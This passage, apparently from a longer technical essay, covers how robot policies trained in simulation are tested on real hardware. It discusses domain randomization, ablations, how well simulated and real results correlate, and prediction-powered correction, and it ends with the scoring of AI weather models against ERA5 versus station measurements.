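Under P, each parameter is usually drawn uniformly between a low and a high value. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the choice of these ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). Their program starts from a single calibrated setting and regularly tests the policy with one parameter at the edge of its range. It widens the range if the policy averages at least 20 successes per episode there, and narrows it if the policy averages 10 or fewer.

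System identification fits the simulator's parameters to measurements of the robot:

θ* = argmin over θ of Σ_t ‖y_real(t) − y_sim(t; θ)‖²

Here y is a measured quantity such as a joint's position, and the real and simulated robots receive the same commands. *AdaDexTrack* (2026), for example, sends sine-wave commands to each joint of a robot arm and hand, then picks the stiffness and damping that make the simulated joint best match the recorded motion. The fit can go wrong the same way O'Hagan's straight line does, when a false parameter value compensates for physics that the simulator lacks.

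A learned residual correction adds the missing part:

next state = simulator(state, action) + g(state, action)

The function g is usually a small network trained on the differences between real and simulated next states. It applies Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term at every time step and, like that term, is less reliable far from the data. Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) note in *Simulation Distillation* that such methods often assume access to object positions and contact labels, which a robot with only cameras and joint sensors may not have.

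Engineers can also change the robot to match the simulator. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) adds a controller that makes each real motor respond like the simulator's idealized one, and demonstrates transfer on an arm, a wheeled-legged robot and a walking humanoid. Success with this method is weak evidence that the simulator described the original motors correctly.

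### What success after randomization shows

If a policy trained with domain randomization works on the real robot, the real conditions were within the range that the policy can handle. The policy may be insensitive to the physics, like the one that halves the distance at each step, or it may estimate the physics from the robot's recent motion and adjust its actions.

Akkaya and colleagues trained one network with memory to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand, and another to solve a Rubik's cube. They found signs that the cube network adapted to the particular simulation it was in. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased the network's memory partway through a trial, the next flip was slow again. They also trained a small network to predict the cube's properties from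 that memory. Its predictions were close to guessing at the start of a trial, but within ten seconds of simulated motion it could tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time. For the cube's mass, its accuracy was only 50% to 60%.

Erasing the memory is better evidence than the readout because it shows that the policy uses what it stores. It doesn't show that physical parameters are the useful part, since the memory may also hold information about how the cube was moving. The trials were also simulated, so some combination of simulator parameters was always exactly right. On the real hand, the policy may infer a wrong combination that happens to work.

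The robot trials show how much the randomization matters. A trial on the block task ended when the robot completed 50 successful turns, dropped the block or ran out of time. The table gives the average number of successful turns per trial, across 500 simulated trials and 10 real ones.

| Randomization during training | Simulator | Real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
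| Automatic ranges, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies differed only in their randomization. They did about equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges averaged five times as many turns on the real hand. Wider ranges may have helped by forcing the policy to adapt or by making it more cautious, but the scores alone don't show which.

With the Rubik's cube, the best policy completed a difficult 43-move sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. It could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied fingers together. It had never trained under those conditions, so the tests suggest that it can tolerate more than its training covered, although the researchers did not count successes.

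Randomization doesn't always help. *FinsSim* (2026), which trained controllers for an underwater robot, found that the effect of randomization depended on the task, the water model and the random seed. Some of the randomized water conditions may never occur in reality, and a policy trained to handle them can do worse in real conditions.

### How much a few trials can show

Robot trials are slow, so many studies run only ten or twenty per policy. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a policy that fails almost a third of the time. A policy with a true success rate of p succeeds ten times in a row with probability p¹⁰, and the lower end of a two-sided 95% exact interval is the value of p that makes this probability 2.5%. Solving p¹⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.69.

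| Result | Lowest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 48% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% |
| 20 of 20 | 83% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% |

OpenAI's 2 successes in 10 trials give a confidence interval of 3% to 56% for the true success rate. *RoboPSer* (2026) tried to teach a robot hand to spin a pen on ten tasks. Policies trained in a carefully calibrated simulator failed all 50 trials on each task, so the true success rate on each is probably below about 7%.

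Comparing two policies takes more trials than judging one. If one policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials and another in 5 of 10, equally good policies would differ by at least this much about 35% of the time. Testing both under matched conditions can help. *SimRetract* (2026), which studies a robot that takes over surgical retractors, presents the retractor to each policy in the same 50 ways and counts only the cases where one policy succeeds and the other fails. If one policy won 10 of 11 such cases, a result this lopsided would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

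These calculations cover only chance variation between trials of the same policy on the same robot. An earlier OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 turns of the block in its original tests. When Akkaya and colleagues ran it again, it averaged 4.0, presumably because they had since modified the hand and its surroundings. More trials on the original hand would not have revealed this sensitivity to changes in the setup.

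### Removing one part of the simulator

An ablation can show which parts of a simulator a successful policy depended on. Researchers remove one feature from the simulator, train a new policy and run it on the same robot. If the new policy does much worse, the feature mattered for transfer, and if it does equally well, the feature wasn't necessary for that task.

A well-known early example is ANYmal, a four-legged robot whose motors drive its joints through springs. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a small network to predict each joint's torque from its recent position errors and velocities. They collected the training data on the real robot in less than four minutes, then added the network to an otherwise conventional simulator. The network's typical torque error was 0.74 newton-meters, compared with 3.55 for a model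 that assumed the motors obeyed every command instantly.

With policies trained using this actuator network, the robot walked, ran and got up from a fall in all nine poses tested. With policies trained using the ideal motor, it fell before completing a step. The same happened with a hand-built motor model that the researchers had spent more than a week tuning. In both cases the robot's legs shook violently, which Hwangbo and colleagues attribute to delays that neither model reproduced accurately.

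The comparison shows that the policy needed a good motor model, but the models differed in several ways, so it doesn't show which property of the motor mattered most. Not every property had to be right, since the policies kept working for more than three months while the robot's weight changed by about two kilograms and it received a new drive with a spring three times as stiff. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes a similar case from 2018, in which randomization was not enough for another four-legged robot until the engineers improved the motor model.

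In *Learning to Throw*, Zhai, Raimondi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to fly a small quadrotor that swings a tennis ball on a cable and releases it toward a target. They fitted the simulated quadrotor to measurements of the real one, trained the policy and threw the ball at a target two meters away. They then retrained the policy, leaving out one of four features at a time.

| Simulator | Real throws | Average landing error |
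|---|---|---|
| Full model | 30 | 9 cm |
| Without aerodynamics | 5 | 34 cm |
| Motors respond instantly | 5 | 25 cm |
| Simplified flight controller | 5 | 39 cm |
| Rigid rod instead of cable | 5 | 31 cm |

Every omission raised the error, and three of them made the ball fall short. The evidence is weakest for the motor response, where the five throws varied so much that a rough 95% interval for the increase in error runs from about zero to 33 centimeters. Zhai and colleagues deployed the best of five full-model policies, which slightly favors the full model, but the five differed by less than 3 centimeters in simulation.

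The ablations were much more informative than switching physics engines. When Zhai and colleagues ran their policy in Newton instead of PhysX, its simulated error rose by only 0.3 centimeters. Both engines used the same model of the quadrotor's motors, controller and aerodynamics, so the switch left three of the four important features unchanged.

Leaving aerodynamics out of training made a noticeable difference, so the full-model policy evidently learned to throw in a way that suits the real air forces, at least for this quadrotor and these throws. Throwing is a good task for this test because the policy can't correct its errors after releasing the ball.

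### Training policies on deliberate errors

Researchers can also add a known error to a simulator and see whether the policy learns it. *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity* (Qian, Luo and colleagues, 2026) did this with a robot that moves an ultrasound probe over an artificial abdomen until it reaches a chosen view. Policies trained in the normal simulator, a network that generates an image for each probe position, succeeded in 390 of 400 real trials.

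For the first experiment with deliberate errors, they built a simulator from real ultrasound images, each stored with the position where it was recorded. They then made the simulator return images from slightly wrong positions. The error at each position stayed the same throughout training, and the target's image was always correct. The table shows successes out of 100.

| Average position error | In the simulator | On the robot |
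|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 2.5 mm | 100 | 98 |
| 5 mm | 100 | 69 |
| 10 mm | 78 | 11 |

Every training image was real, so unrealistic images can't have caused the failures. The policies had learned a relationship between the probe's position and the image that was off by an average of 5 millimeters. This error did no harm in the simulator but caused 31 failures on the robot.

The policy trained with the 2.5-millimeter error is just as informative, because it succeeded in 98 real trials even though its simulator was wrong. In a second experiment, Qian and colleagues distorted the anatomy in the generated images by about 4.5 millimeters, and the policy succeeded in all 100 real trials. A hundred successes give a narrow interval for the success rate, but a researcher could not have inferred the distortion from them.

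At about 5.5 millimeters, success on the robot collapsed to 2 in 100. Qian and colleagues explain such sudden failures with a bound on the probe's typical distance from the target:

next distance ≤ ρ·(current distance) + β

Errors that stay the same as the probe moves increase β, while errors that grow with its movements increase ρ. If β is 1 millimeter, the probe settles within 2 millimeters of the target when ρ is 0.5 and within 10 millimeters when ρ is 0.9. When ρ is 1 or more, the bound no longer guarantees that the probe approaches the target. A policy can therefore tolerate a growing error for a while and then fail abruptly.

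They also propose a measure of how quickly the mismatch grows with probe movement, and report that higher values go with lower real-world success. This holds within each experiment, but no single threshold applies across experiments. Success had already fallen to 69% at a value of 18 in the first experiment but was still 100% at 133 in the second, so an engineer couldn't use the number alone to decide whether a new simulator was good enough.

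### Adapting a simulated model on hardware

Some methods let the robot correct what it learned in simulation. SimDist, a method from Levy and colleagues, trains a learned simulator on data from a physics simulator. One part compresses the robot's sensor readings into a short list of numbers, a second predicts how a series of actions will change those numbers, and others estimate how good the predicted outcome is. A planner compares many series of actions and favors those with the best predicted outcomes.

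On the real robot, SimDist retrains only the part that predicts change. The retraining minimizes the squared difference between the numbers this part predicts and those computed from the next real sensor readings. After training on 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as competing methods on four tasks. The tasks were inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg, with 20 trials per measurement, and walking over a slippery slope and soft foam, with 15 trials each.

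On the slope, Levy and colleagues compared the model's predictions with a real walk that they had kept out of training. Before adaptation, the model predicted that the robot's front left foot would stay in place on the Teflon surface, but the foot slipped. After adaptation, the model predicted the slip, and its average prediction error fell from 0.076 to 0.019. Such a prediction is more direct evidence of what a model learned than whether the robot crossed the slope.

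A physics simulator can represent a slippery floor, so the wrong prediction may come from training data with too few surfaces like this one rather than from a simulator artifact. The foam is a clearer case of missing physics, because the simulator didn't model its softness.

The parts that SimDist left unchanged seem to have carried over to the real world fairly well. In one successful peg insertion, the estimated value rose as the robot made progress, and in a failed one it fell sharply when the robot dropped the peg. Retraining the part that compresses the sensor readings destroyed performance, but this doesn't prove the original was accurate, because the other parts had learned to work with its outputs and couldn't handle new ones.

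### Finding the cause of a failure

A policy that handles the physics well can still fail because of poor sensing, delays or weak motors. The Rubik's cube policy from Akkaya and colleagues normally received the angles of the cube's faces from sensors inside the cube. When they used cameras instead, the same policy completed an average of 12.8 moves, down from 26.8, and no longer finished the full sequence in any of ten trials. The cube and the hand obeyed the same physics in both tests, so the drop probably came from less accurate sensing.

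Their camera network shows how large a sensing gap can be. When it was trained without randomized lighting, colors and camera positions, its error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomization, the errors were 7 and 8 degrees. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) likewise found that varying the camera position and table height helped robot arms more than any other randomization tested. These changes don't make the simulated physics more accurate.

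The timing of sensor failures can matter too. *NeuRIO* (2026) trained a network in simulation to estimate the relative positions of several robots. Its average error on real data was 14 centimeters when simulated sensor failures lasted for a while, as real ones do, and 24 centimeters when each failure was independent of the one before. Delays can also make a robot shake. *Hand-Eye Autonomous Delivery* (2025) had to add a one-step delay to half of its training simulations to stop the real humanoid from jittering.

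Measurements from partway through a task can narrow down the cause of a failure. Zhai and colleagues compared their policy with an older method that plans each throw using a simplified model. The older method's throws fell short. Under that method, the quadrotor followed its planned path closely and released the ball on time, but the ball left at only 76% to 83% of the planned speed. When the researchers calculated the ball's flight from its measured speed and position at release, they predicted where it landed to within millimeters, so the model of the ball's flight was accurate and the error came from the swing before release.

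*RoboPSer* could not identify the causes of its failures as precisely. It suggests that pen spinning amplifies small errors in friction, contact and motor timing, but the failed trials don't show which of these mattered. *RoboBuilder* (2026), in which an AI agent designs small robots and tests them in simulation, used film of real runs to find physics missing from the simulator. None of the first 15 designs that crossed an obstacle course in simulation did so in reality. The agent then added joints that can break, gears that skip and a battery that weakens under load to the simulator, and fitted the new parameters to the films. After that, 57 of 86 designs that succeeded in simulation also succeeded in reality. The agent added the new physics and fitted the parameters together, so the improvement doesn't show how much each contributed.

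## Matching simulated and real trials of the same robot policies

A zero-shot trial shows whether one policy works on a real robot. To find out whether a simulator is a good guide to real performance in general, researchers run several policies in the simulator and on the robot, from the same starting positions, and compare the scores. If the same policies do best in both, engineers can do much of their testing in simulation.

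This paired design tests how accurately the simulator measures policy performance, and gives only indirect evidence of what any one policy learned. If one policy's performance drops far more than the others' between the simulator and the real robot, that policy may have relied on something that exists only in the simulator. In many of these studies, though, the policies were trained on real data, not in the simulator, so they can't have learned its quirks.

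### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine agents in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, to reach a point given by its coordinates. They scanned a real room, loaded the scan into Habitat, and tested every agent on the same routes in the simulated room and, using a small wheeled robot, in the real one. Each agent made 45 simulated runs and 45 real ones, covering five routes in each of three obstacle layouts, with three runs per route. The real runs took about 40 hours.

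Under the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, nearly all the agents reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. When an agent hit a wall at an angle, the simulator let it slide along the wall, as many video games do to make movement smoother, but the real robot's bump sensors stop it on contact. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so an agent that slid around a corner got credit for a path that cut through the wall.

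Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and retested the same agents in simulation, without any new real runs. The correlation for success rose to 0.844. For a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the simulator ranked five of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order, down from nine.

Their results also suggest that agents trained with sliding had come to depend on it. In a separate set of scanned buildings, turning sliding off lowered the route score by an average of 0.27 for the three agents that had trained with it, and by 0.17 for the six that had trained without it. The second group had also trained with noisy movements, so the difference may not be due to sliding alone. Sliding helps any agent that bumps into things, which would explain why the second group lost points too. Later navigation work, such as *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation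 for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020), kept sliding off so that agents could not exploit it.

### Measuring agreement

The correlation in these studies is usually Pearson's. With S_i for policy i's score in simulation, R_i for its score in reality, and bars for averages over the policies, it is

r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄)/√[Σ(S_i − S̄)²·Σ(R_i − R̄)²]

It equals 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that an engineer choosing between policies doesn't need a straight line, only the right order. Confusing two policies of nearly equal skill also does little harm. They therefore propose the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

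violation(i, j) = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0  
MMRV = average over i of the largest violation(i, j)

Take four policies:

| Policy | Simulation | Reality | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |

The simulator wrongly ranks A above B, but an engineer who picked A would lose only 0.05 in real success rate. The correlation of 0.92 and the MMRV of 0.025 are both good. However, the simulator overrates the policies by 0.19 on average, so it would be a bad way to decide whether any of them is reliable enough to use.

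If the simulator had given B a score of 0.3 and D a score of 0.7, the MMRV would be 0.375. A simulator in which all four policies always failed would have a better (lower) MMRV of 0.24, because the formula counts a tie as a violation only for the worse policy of the pair. A simulator that provides no information about the policies can therefore have a moderate MMRV.

### Simulators for judging policies trained on real data

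Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes that copy two common robot setups. They fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping to recordings of real motion, pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and matched the colors of the objects and the arm. For six policies on three groups of tasks, the correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.924, and the MMRV averaged 0.056. The usual alternative, a measure of how closely a policy's actions match held-out human demonstrations, had a correlation of only 0.308 with real results.

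SIMPLER achieved this with rough physics. When Li and colleagues varied the mass of a can or the friction of the gripper and drawers, success rates changed by up to 15%, but the ranking of the policies stayed mostly the same. So a high correlation is weak evidence that a simulator has the right masses and friction.

SIMPLER also showed that one policy, Octo-Base, was sensitive to the robot arm's colors. The policy never succeeded when the simulated arm had the wrong colors, but succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the corrected versions. Another policy, RT-1-X, was less sensitive. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper to test this in reality, and Octo-Base's performance again dropped more. This is better evidence about a policy than its place in a ranking, because the simulator predicted the effect of a change that nobody had yet tried on the robot.

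Soft objects are harder to simulate. Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, built digital twins, or simulated copies, of particular objects. They filmed a person handling a plush toy or a rope, modeled the object as many small masses joined by springs, and adjusted the springs until the simulated motion matched the film. To produce the simulated images, they scanned the scene with a phone and corrected the scan's colors to match the robot's cameras. They then tested four kinds of policy, each saved at different stages of training, running 16 to 27 episodes per saved copy.

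The table gives the correlations for the full simulator, for versions without one of its parts, and for a simulator built in Nvidia's IsaacLab.

| Simulator | Packing a toy | Threading a rope | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full digital twin | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Colors not corrected | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Physics not fully fitted | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab | could not simulate it stably | 0.237 | 0.649 |

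Wrong colors lowered the correlation more than wrong physics did in two of the three tasks, so a low correlation may have nothing to do with physics. In the block task, changing the friction hardly affected the correlation, as with SIMPLER.

The rope task also shows the problem with MMRV. IsaacLab had a better MMRV than the digital twin with uncorrected colors (0.270 against 0.343), even though its correlation was much lower. Zhang and colleagues explain that policies nearly always failed in IsaacLab, so there were few chances to rank them wrongly.

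### The same policies in three simulators

A correlation from one study may not carry over to other policies and tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two newer benchmarks, VLA-Arena and REALM, using five recent policies and nine tabletop tasks. The researchers ran 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones, and changed one aspect of the tasks at a time. These are the correlations across the five policies:

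| What changed | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.241 | 0.701 | 0.672 |
| Layout of objects | 0.858 | 0.420 | 0.865 |
| Wording of instructions | 0.987 | 0.086 | 0.722 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 0.814 | not tested | 0.882 |
| Average | 0.725 | 0.402 | 0.785 |

SIMPLER's average correlation is less than half of what its developers found. The robot, tasks and policies all differed, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it shows that the correlation depends on the tasks and policies as well as the simulator. *AutoEval* (2025), which tested SIMPLER against automated trials on real robots, also found that its reliability depended on the policy. One policy usually succeeded at putting an eggplant in a sink in reality but did very badly at it in simulation.

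VLA-Arena was almost perfect for changes in wording but nearly useless for changes in appearance, a difference its average hides. REALM was also the only one of the three simulators to reproduce which changes hurt the policies most in reality, where unfamiliar objects did the most harm and layout came second. The study concludes that simulators that make policies fail for realistic reasons also rank those policies better. That is plausible, but three simulators are too few to establish it.

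The researchers then briefly trained the policies on demonstrations from REALM before testing them. REALM's average correlation rose to 0.878. The best amount was 10 demonstrations per task. With 20, REALM was worse at reproducing which changes harm a policy than with no extra training. The researchers attribute this to policies overfitting to the simulator, for example by paying less attention to the wording of instructions. If so, the policies had started to learn the simulator's quirks, which affected how they responded to changes but left their ranking reasonably accurate.

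### Video models as test beds

Building a simulated scene by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers run the policy inside a video model that takes the robot's actions as input. The policy responds to the generated images as it would to images from the robot's cameras. *WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such models as a reliable substitute for real trials.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People judged whether each eight-second simulated video showed a success. The simulated success rates ranked the versions accurately but were lower than the robot's real success rates. The study used more than 1,600 real trials in total.

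The researchers also edited the starting images to add a distracting toy, a colored cloth or an unfamiliar object, then recreated those scenes on a real table. For the best policy, predicted and real success had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change. The video model correctly predicted that distracting toys would do the least harm and unfamiliar objects the most. It also showed how the policy would fail, for example by reaching for a more familiar banana when told to put a pink brush in a bowl.

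Other groups report higher figures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies on the same 90 sessions each and found a correlation of 0.983. In that study the video model received each policy's recorded actions, so the policy didn't have to react to the generated images.

### Missed grasps that become successes

Simulated and real success rates can correlate highly even when the model gets individual episodes wrong. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven learned simulators the first image and recorded actions from 335 real episodes, then compared each generated video with what had happened. About 40% of the attempts in the human-operated episodes were failures, included because a simulator that always shows success would score well on successful attempts alone.

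In one example, the real gripper closes beside a piece of fruit and comes up empty, while the simulated video shows it lifting the fruit. In another, the simulated arm moves almost correctly, but the drawer stays open, whereas the real robot closed it.

The table gives scores out of 100 for one robot, over the first 30 seconds and over whole episodes of about two minutes. The motion score measures whether the arm and objects are in the right places. The outcome score measures how many statements, such as "the green cup is grasped by the gripper", are true of the video.

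| Learned simulator | Motion, 30 s | Outcome, 30 s | Motion, whole episode | Outcome, whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 81 | 73 | 73 | 60 |
| Cosmos 3 | 67 | 53 | 25 | 33 |
| Ctrl-World | 57 | 51 | 29 | 38 |
| IRASim | 54 | 56 | 38 | 42 |
| DreamDojo | 54 | 53 | 18 | 38 |

Most of the difficulty is in predicting how the objects move. When Duan and colleagues split the 30-second motion score into arm and objects, Cosmos 3 got 89.4 for the arm but 45.4 for the objects, and IRASim got 78.8 and 29.1. Every simulator they tested had this gap. The recorded actions largely determine where the arm goes, so a model can draw the arm well without modeling contact. Whether the gripper lifts a piece of fruit depends on friction and a few millimeters of position.

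The vision-language model that gives the outcome score is probably somewhat lenient. Duan and colleagues replaced 40 final images with earlier ones from before the outcome had changed. A perfect judge should have scored these close to zero, but the score fell by only 68% on average. Invented failures and invented successes also count the same, so the score doesn't show how much a simulator would inflate a policy's success rate.

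*DreamTrue* (2026) measured the inflation in success rates, using a conventional simulator in place of reality. A straight line fitted to the results from its comparison model predicted a success rate of about 9% for a policy that always failed, and almost no inflation for a policy that always succeeded. The model had generated successful endings for failed grasps.

Such errors can leave the correlation unchanged. Suppose a learned simulator shows one failure in five as a success. A policy with a true success rate of 10% then scores 28%, and one with 60% scores 68%. All policies stay on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0. The ranking can change if the simulator shows some kinds of failure as successes more often than others. Suppose it turns half of all missed grasps into successes but always shows a failure when the robot goes to the wrong object. A policy that succeeds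 half the time and otherwise misses its grasp will score 75%, and so rank above a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and otherwise picks the wrong object.

*WorldFailBench* (2026) compared how policies failed in seven learned simulators with how they failed in a reference environment. Even the simulator that best tracked success rates did not reliably reproduce why policies fail or where success turns into failure. One simulator kept predicting a high success rate after the researchers had moved a basket far enough for the policy's success rate to collapse in the reference environment.

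### When a correlation misleads

With few policies, a high correlation can be luck. *DREAM* (2026) reports correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 for two tasks, with only three policies in each. A simulator that ranked policies at random would put three in the right order one time in six. If the simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, the correlation across three policies would exceed 0.98 about 6% of the time.

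*SO-101 Bench* (2026) reports this uncertainty more openly. Its simulator ranked five policies in the same order as the real trials over 45 episodes, giving an MMRV of zero, but the 95% interval for the MMRV extends to 0.169. The correlation is 0.90, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.97. The MMRV interval comes from resampling episodes within each policy, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from the choice of policies.

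A narrow range of skill can instead make a good simulator look bad. Suppose a simulator gives every policy's true success rate exactly, and each policy gets 20 real trials. Chance alone then typically shifts a real score of around 50% by about 11 percentage points. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the correlation between simulated and real scores will be about 0.9. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the correlation will be about 0.4. This happened in the Veo study with unfamiliar objects, where all the policies did badly and were hard to tell apart.

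Researchers can therefore raise the correlation by including a few policies that almost always fail. SIMPLER's six policies included one from the beginning of training. *Tacinf* (2026), which presents a system for robots with touch sensors, handles this well. Two of its baselines failed completely both in simulation and on the robot, so it recalculated the correlation without them and still got 0.961.

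Mixing tasks can have a similar effect. *MANIGUARD* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91 for task success, but its twelve data points came from only three policies under different conditions. Part of that correlation may arise because conditions that are hard for the real robot are also hard in simulation. *MANIGUARD* concludes that its simulator can predict which policy is safer but not how unsafe each one is. *X2Real* (2026) compared simulated and real results for a single policy and found a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, but 0.84 once it included tasks that need precision.

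Tuning the simulator on the same real trials also inflates the correlation. Kadian and colleagues tested 22 settings, with sliding on or off at each of eleven levels of movement noise, and kept the one that best matched the robot. If all 22 had been unrelated to the real results and independent of each other, the best correlation would still have exceeded 0.6 more than half the time. It would have reached 0.844 less than 5% of the time, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, and there is a good physical reason why sliding would matter. The finding that no movement noise worked best is more doubtful, because real robots never move exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model didn't match the robot.

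The same caution applies to REALM's choice of 10 demonstrations, which also depended on comparisons with real results. Testing the chosen setting on new policies with new real trials would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Even a perfect ranking doesn't tell an engineer how often a policy will succeed in reality. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions, can estimate this from an inaccurate simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied it to robots. One version of their estimate is

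estimated success = (1/N)·Σ f_j + (1/n)·Σ (Y_i − f_i)

The first sum is over N scenes that the researchers run only in simulation, where f_j is the simulated score. The second sum is over n scenes that they run both in simulation and on the real robot, where Y_i is the real score and f_i is the simulated one. The second term measures the simulator's average error and corrects for it.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 simulated scenes. In 50 other scenes, it succeeds 32 times in simulation and 26 times on the robot. The correction is (26 − 32)/50 = −0.12, so the estimated real success rate is 58%. The 50 real trials alone would give an estimate of 52%.

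The simulation helps more when the paired trials agree more often. For example, if the policy succeeded only in simulation in 8 of the 50 scenes and only on the robot in 2, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 6.3 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the real trials alone. Getting the same precision without a simulator would take about 64 real trials.

With very many simulated scenes, the remaining uncertainty comes almost entirely from the correction. The method is then more precise than real trials alone only if Y − f, the difference between the real and simulated scores, varies less than Y. If the two scores are equally variable, the variance of Y − f is 2(1 − ρ) times that of Y, where ρ is the correlation between the scores across scenes, so the simulator helps only if ρ is above 0.5. This is a much harder test than ranking policies, because the simulator has to predict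 which scenes a given policy will fail in.

Badithela and colleagues tried the method on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen objects. They took a policy trained only on a tomato and tested it on 60 objects both in simulation and on the real robot, and on up to 700 more in simulation only. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach an equally narrow interval. For a more general policy, π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed over 20% fewer real trials.

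When they left out the hardest of the four starting positions for π0, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared, even though the simulator and policy were the same. The simulator's results distinguished the hard position from the easy ones but didn't predict the smaller differences among the easy ones.

The corrected interval is valid even then, which is the method's main advantage over trusting a correlation. But the paired scenes must be a random sample of the same population as the simulated ones. Badithela and colleagues took their extra simulated objects from an online library and their real ones from a collection of about 120 toys, because no large set of objects exists in both forms. They removed library objects unlike any of the toys, but if the rest are easier to grasp than the toys, the estimate will be too high and the correction won't account for the difference.

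*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the same approach for fine manipulation and draws its paired scenes at random from the full set. In both studies, each correction applies to only one policy. A policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator needs a larger correction than one that doesn't, so engineers have to run new real trials for every policy they want to judge.

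## Checking against measurements the simulator did not produce

Researchers can check a robot policy by running it on a real robot. They can check a weather model against thermometer and rain gauge readings, and a model of how atoms interact against laboratory results. Many published scores instead use simulator output as the reference, which rewards a model for copying the simulator's errors, as with the upwind solver.

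Suppose a reanalysis always makes a certain valley 1 degree too warm. Two models forecast the valley's temperature with the same random error of 2 degrees, but only one of them has learned the extra degree. Their root-mean-square errors depend on the reference:

| Model | Against the reanalysis | Against an accurate thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Learned the extra degree | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Did not learn it | 2.24 | 2.00 |

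For any single forecast,

model − world = (model − reference) + (reference − world)

A score against the reanalysis measures only the first bracket, so it ranks the worse model first.

### Weather models scored against ERA5

Most published scores for AI weather models treat ERA5 as the truth, although ERA5 is partly model output and most of the AI models were trained on it. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) is a typical recent case, in which every forecast starts from ERA5 and is scored against it. This does little harm there because the study compares each model with a version of itself that calculates with fewer digits.

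Independent measurements matter more for rainfall. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) points out that ERA5 underestimates rainfall over the United States, and that models may inherit this dry bias without anyone noticing if ERA5 is also the reference. The study therefore scored forecasts against weather station measurements. But many stations lack long records, so its thresholds for extreme rain still came from ERA5.

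*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compares eight AI climate models from six groups. Each model simulates the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the historical sea surface temperatures. To make the comparison meaningful, Henn and colleagues required every model to train only on ERA5 data up to 2014. They score the results against ERA5 too, for consistency with the training, but acknowledge that observations poorly constrain ERA5's surface rainfall and some of its climate trends.

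Scoring against ERA5 is a sensible way to compare the AI models' designs, since they all had the same data and target. It is less suitable for comparing them with a conventional climate model, which they roughly matched. The conventional model did not learn from ERA5, so ERA5's errors lower its score but not the score of a model that copied them.

Henn and colleagues guarded against another shortcut by leaving carbon dioxide out of the inputs. Because carbon dioxide rises steadily, a model can use it to infer the date and learn when individual events such as major El Niños happened.

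### Forecasts of the Indian monsoon

*MAUSAM* (Gupta, Sheshadri and Suri, 2025) tested seven AI models over India, with a focus on the monsoon. It compared their forecasts of surface temperature and wind in 2022 with measurements from 458 weather stations, and with ERA5 and ECMWF's own forecasts. Average errors were 15% to 45% larger against the stations than against ERA5.

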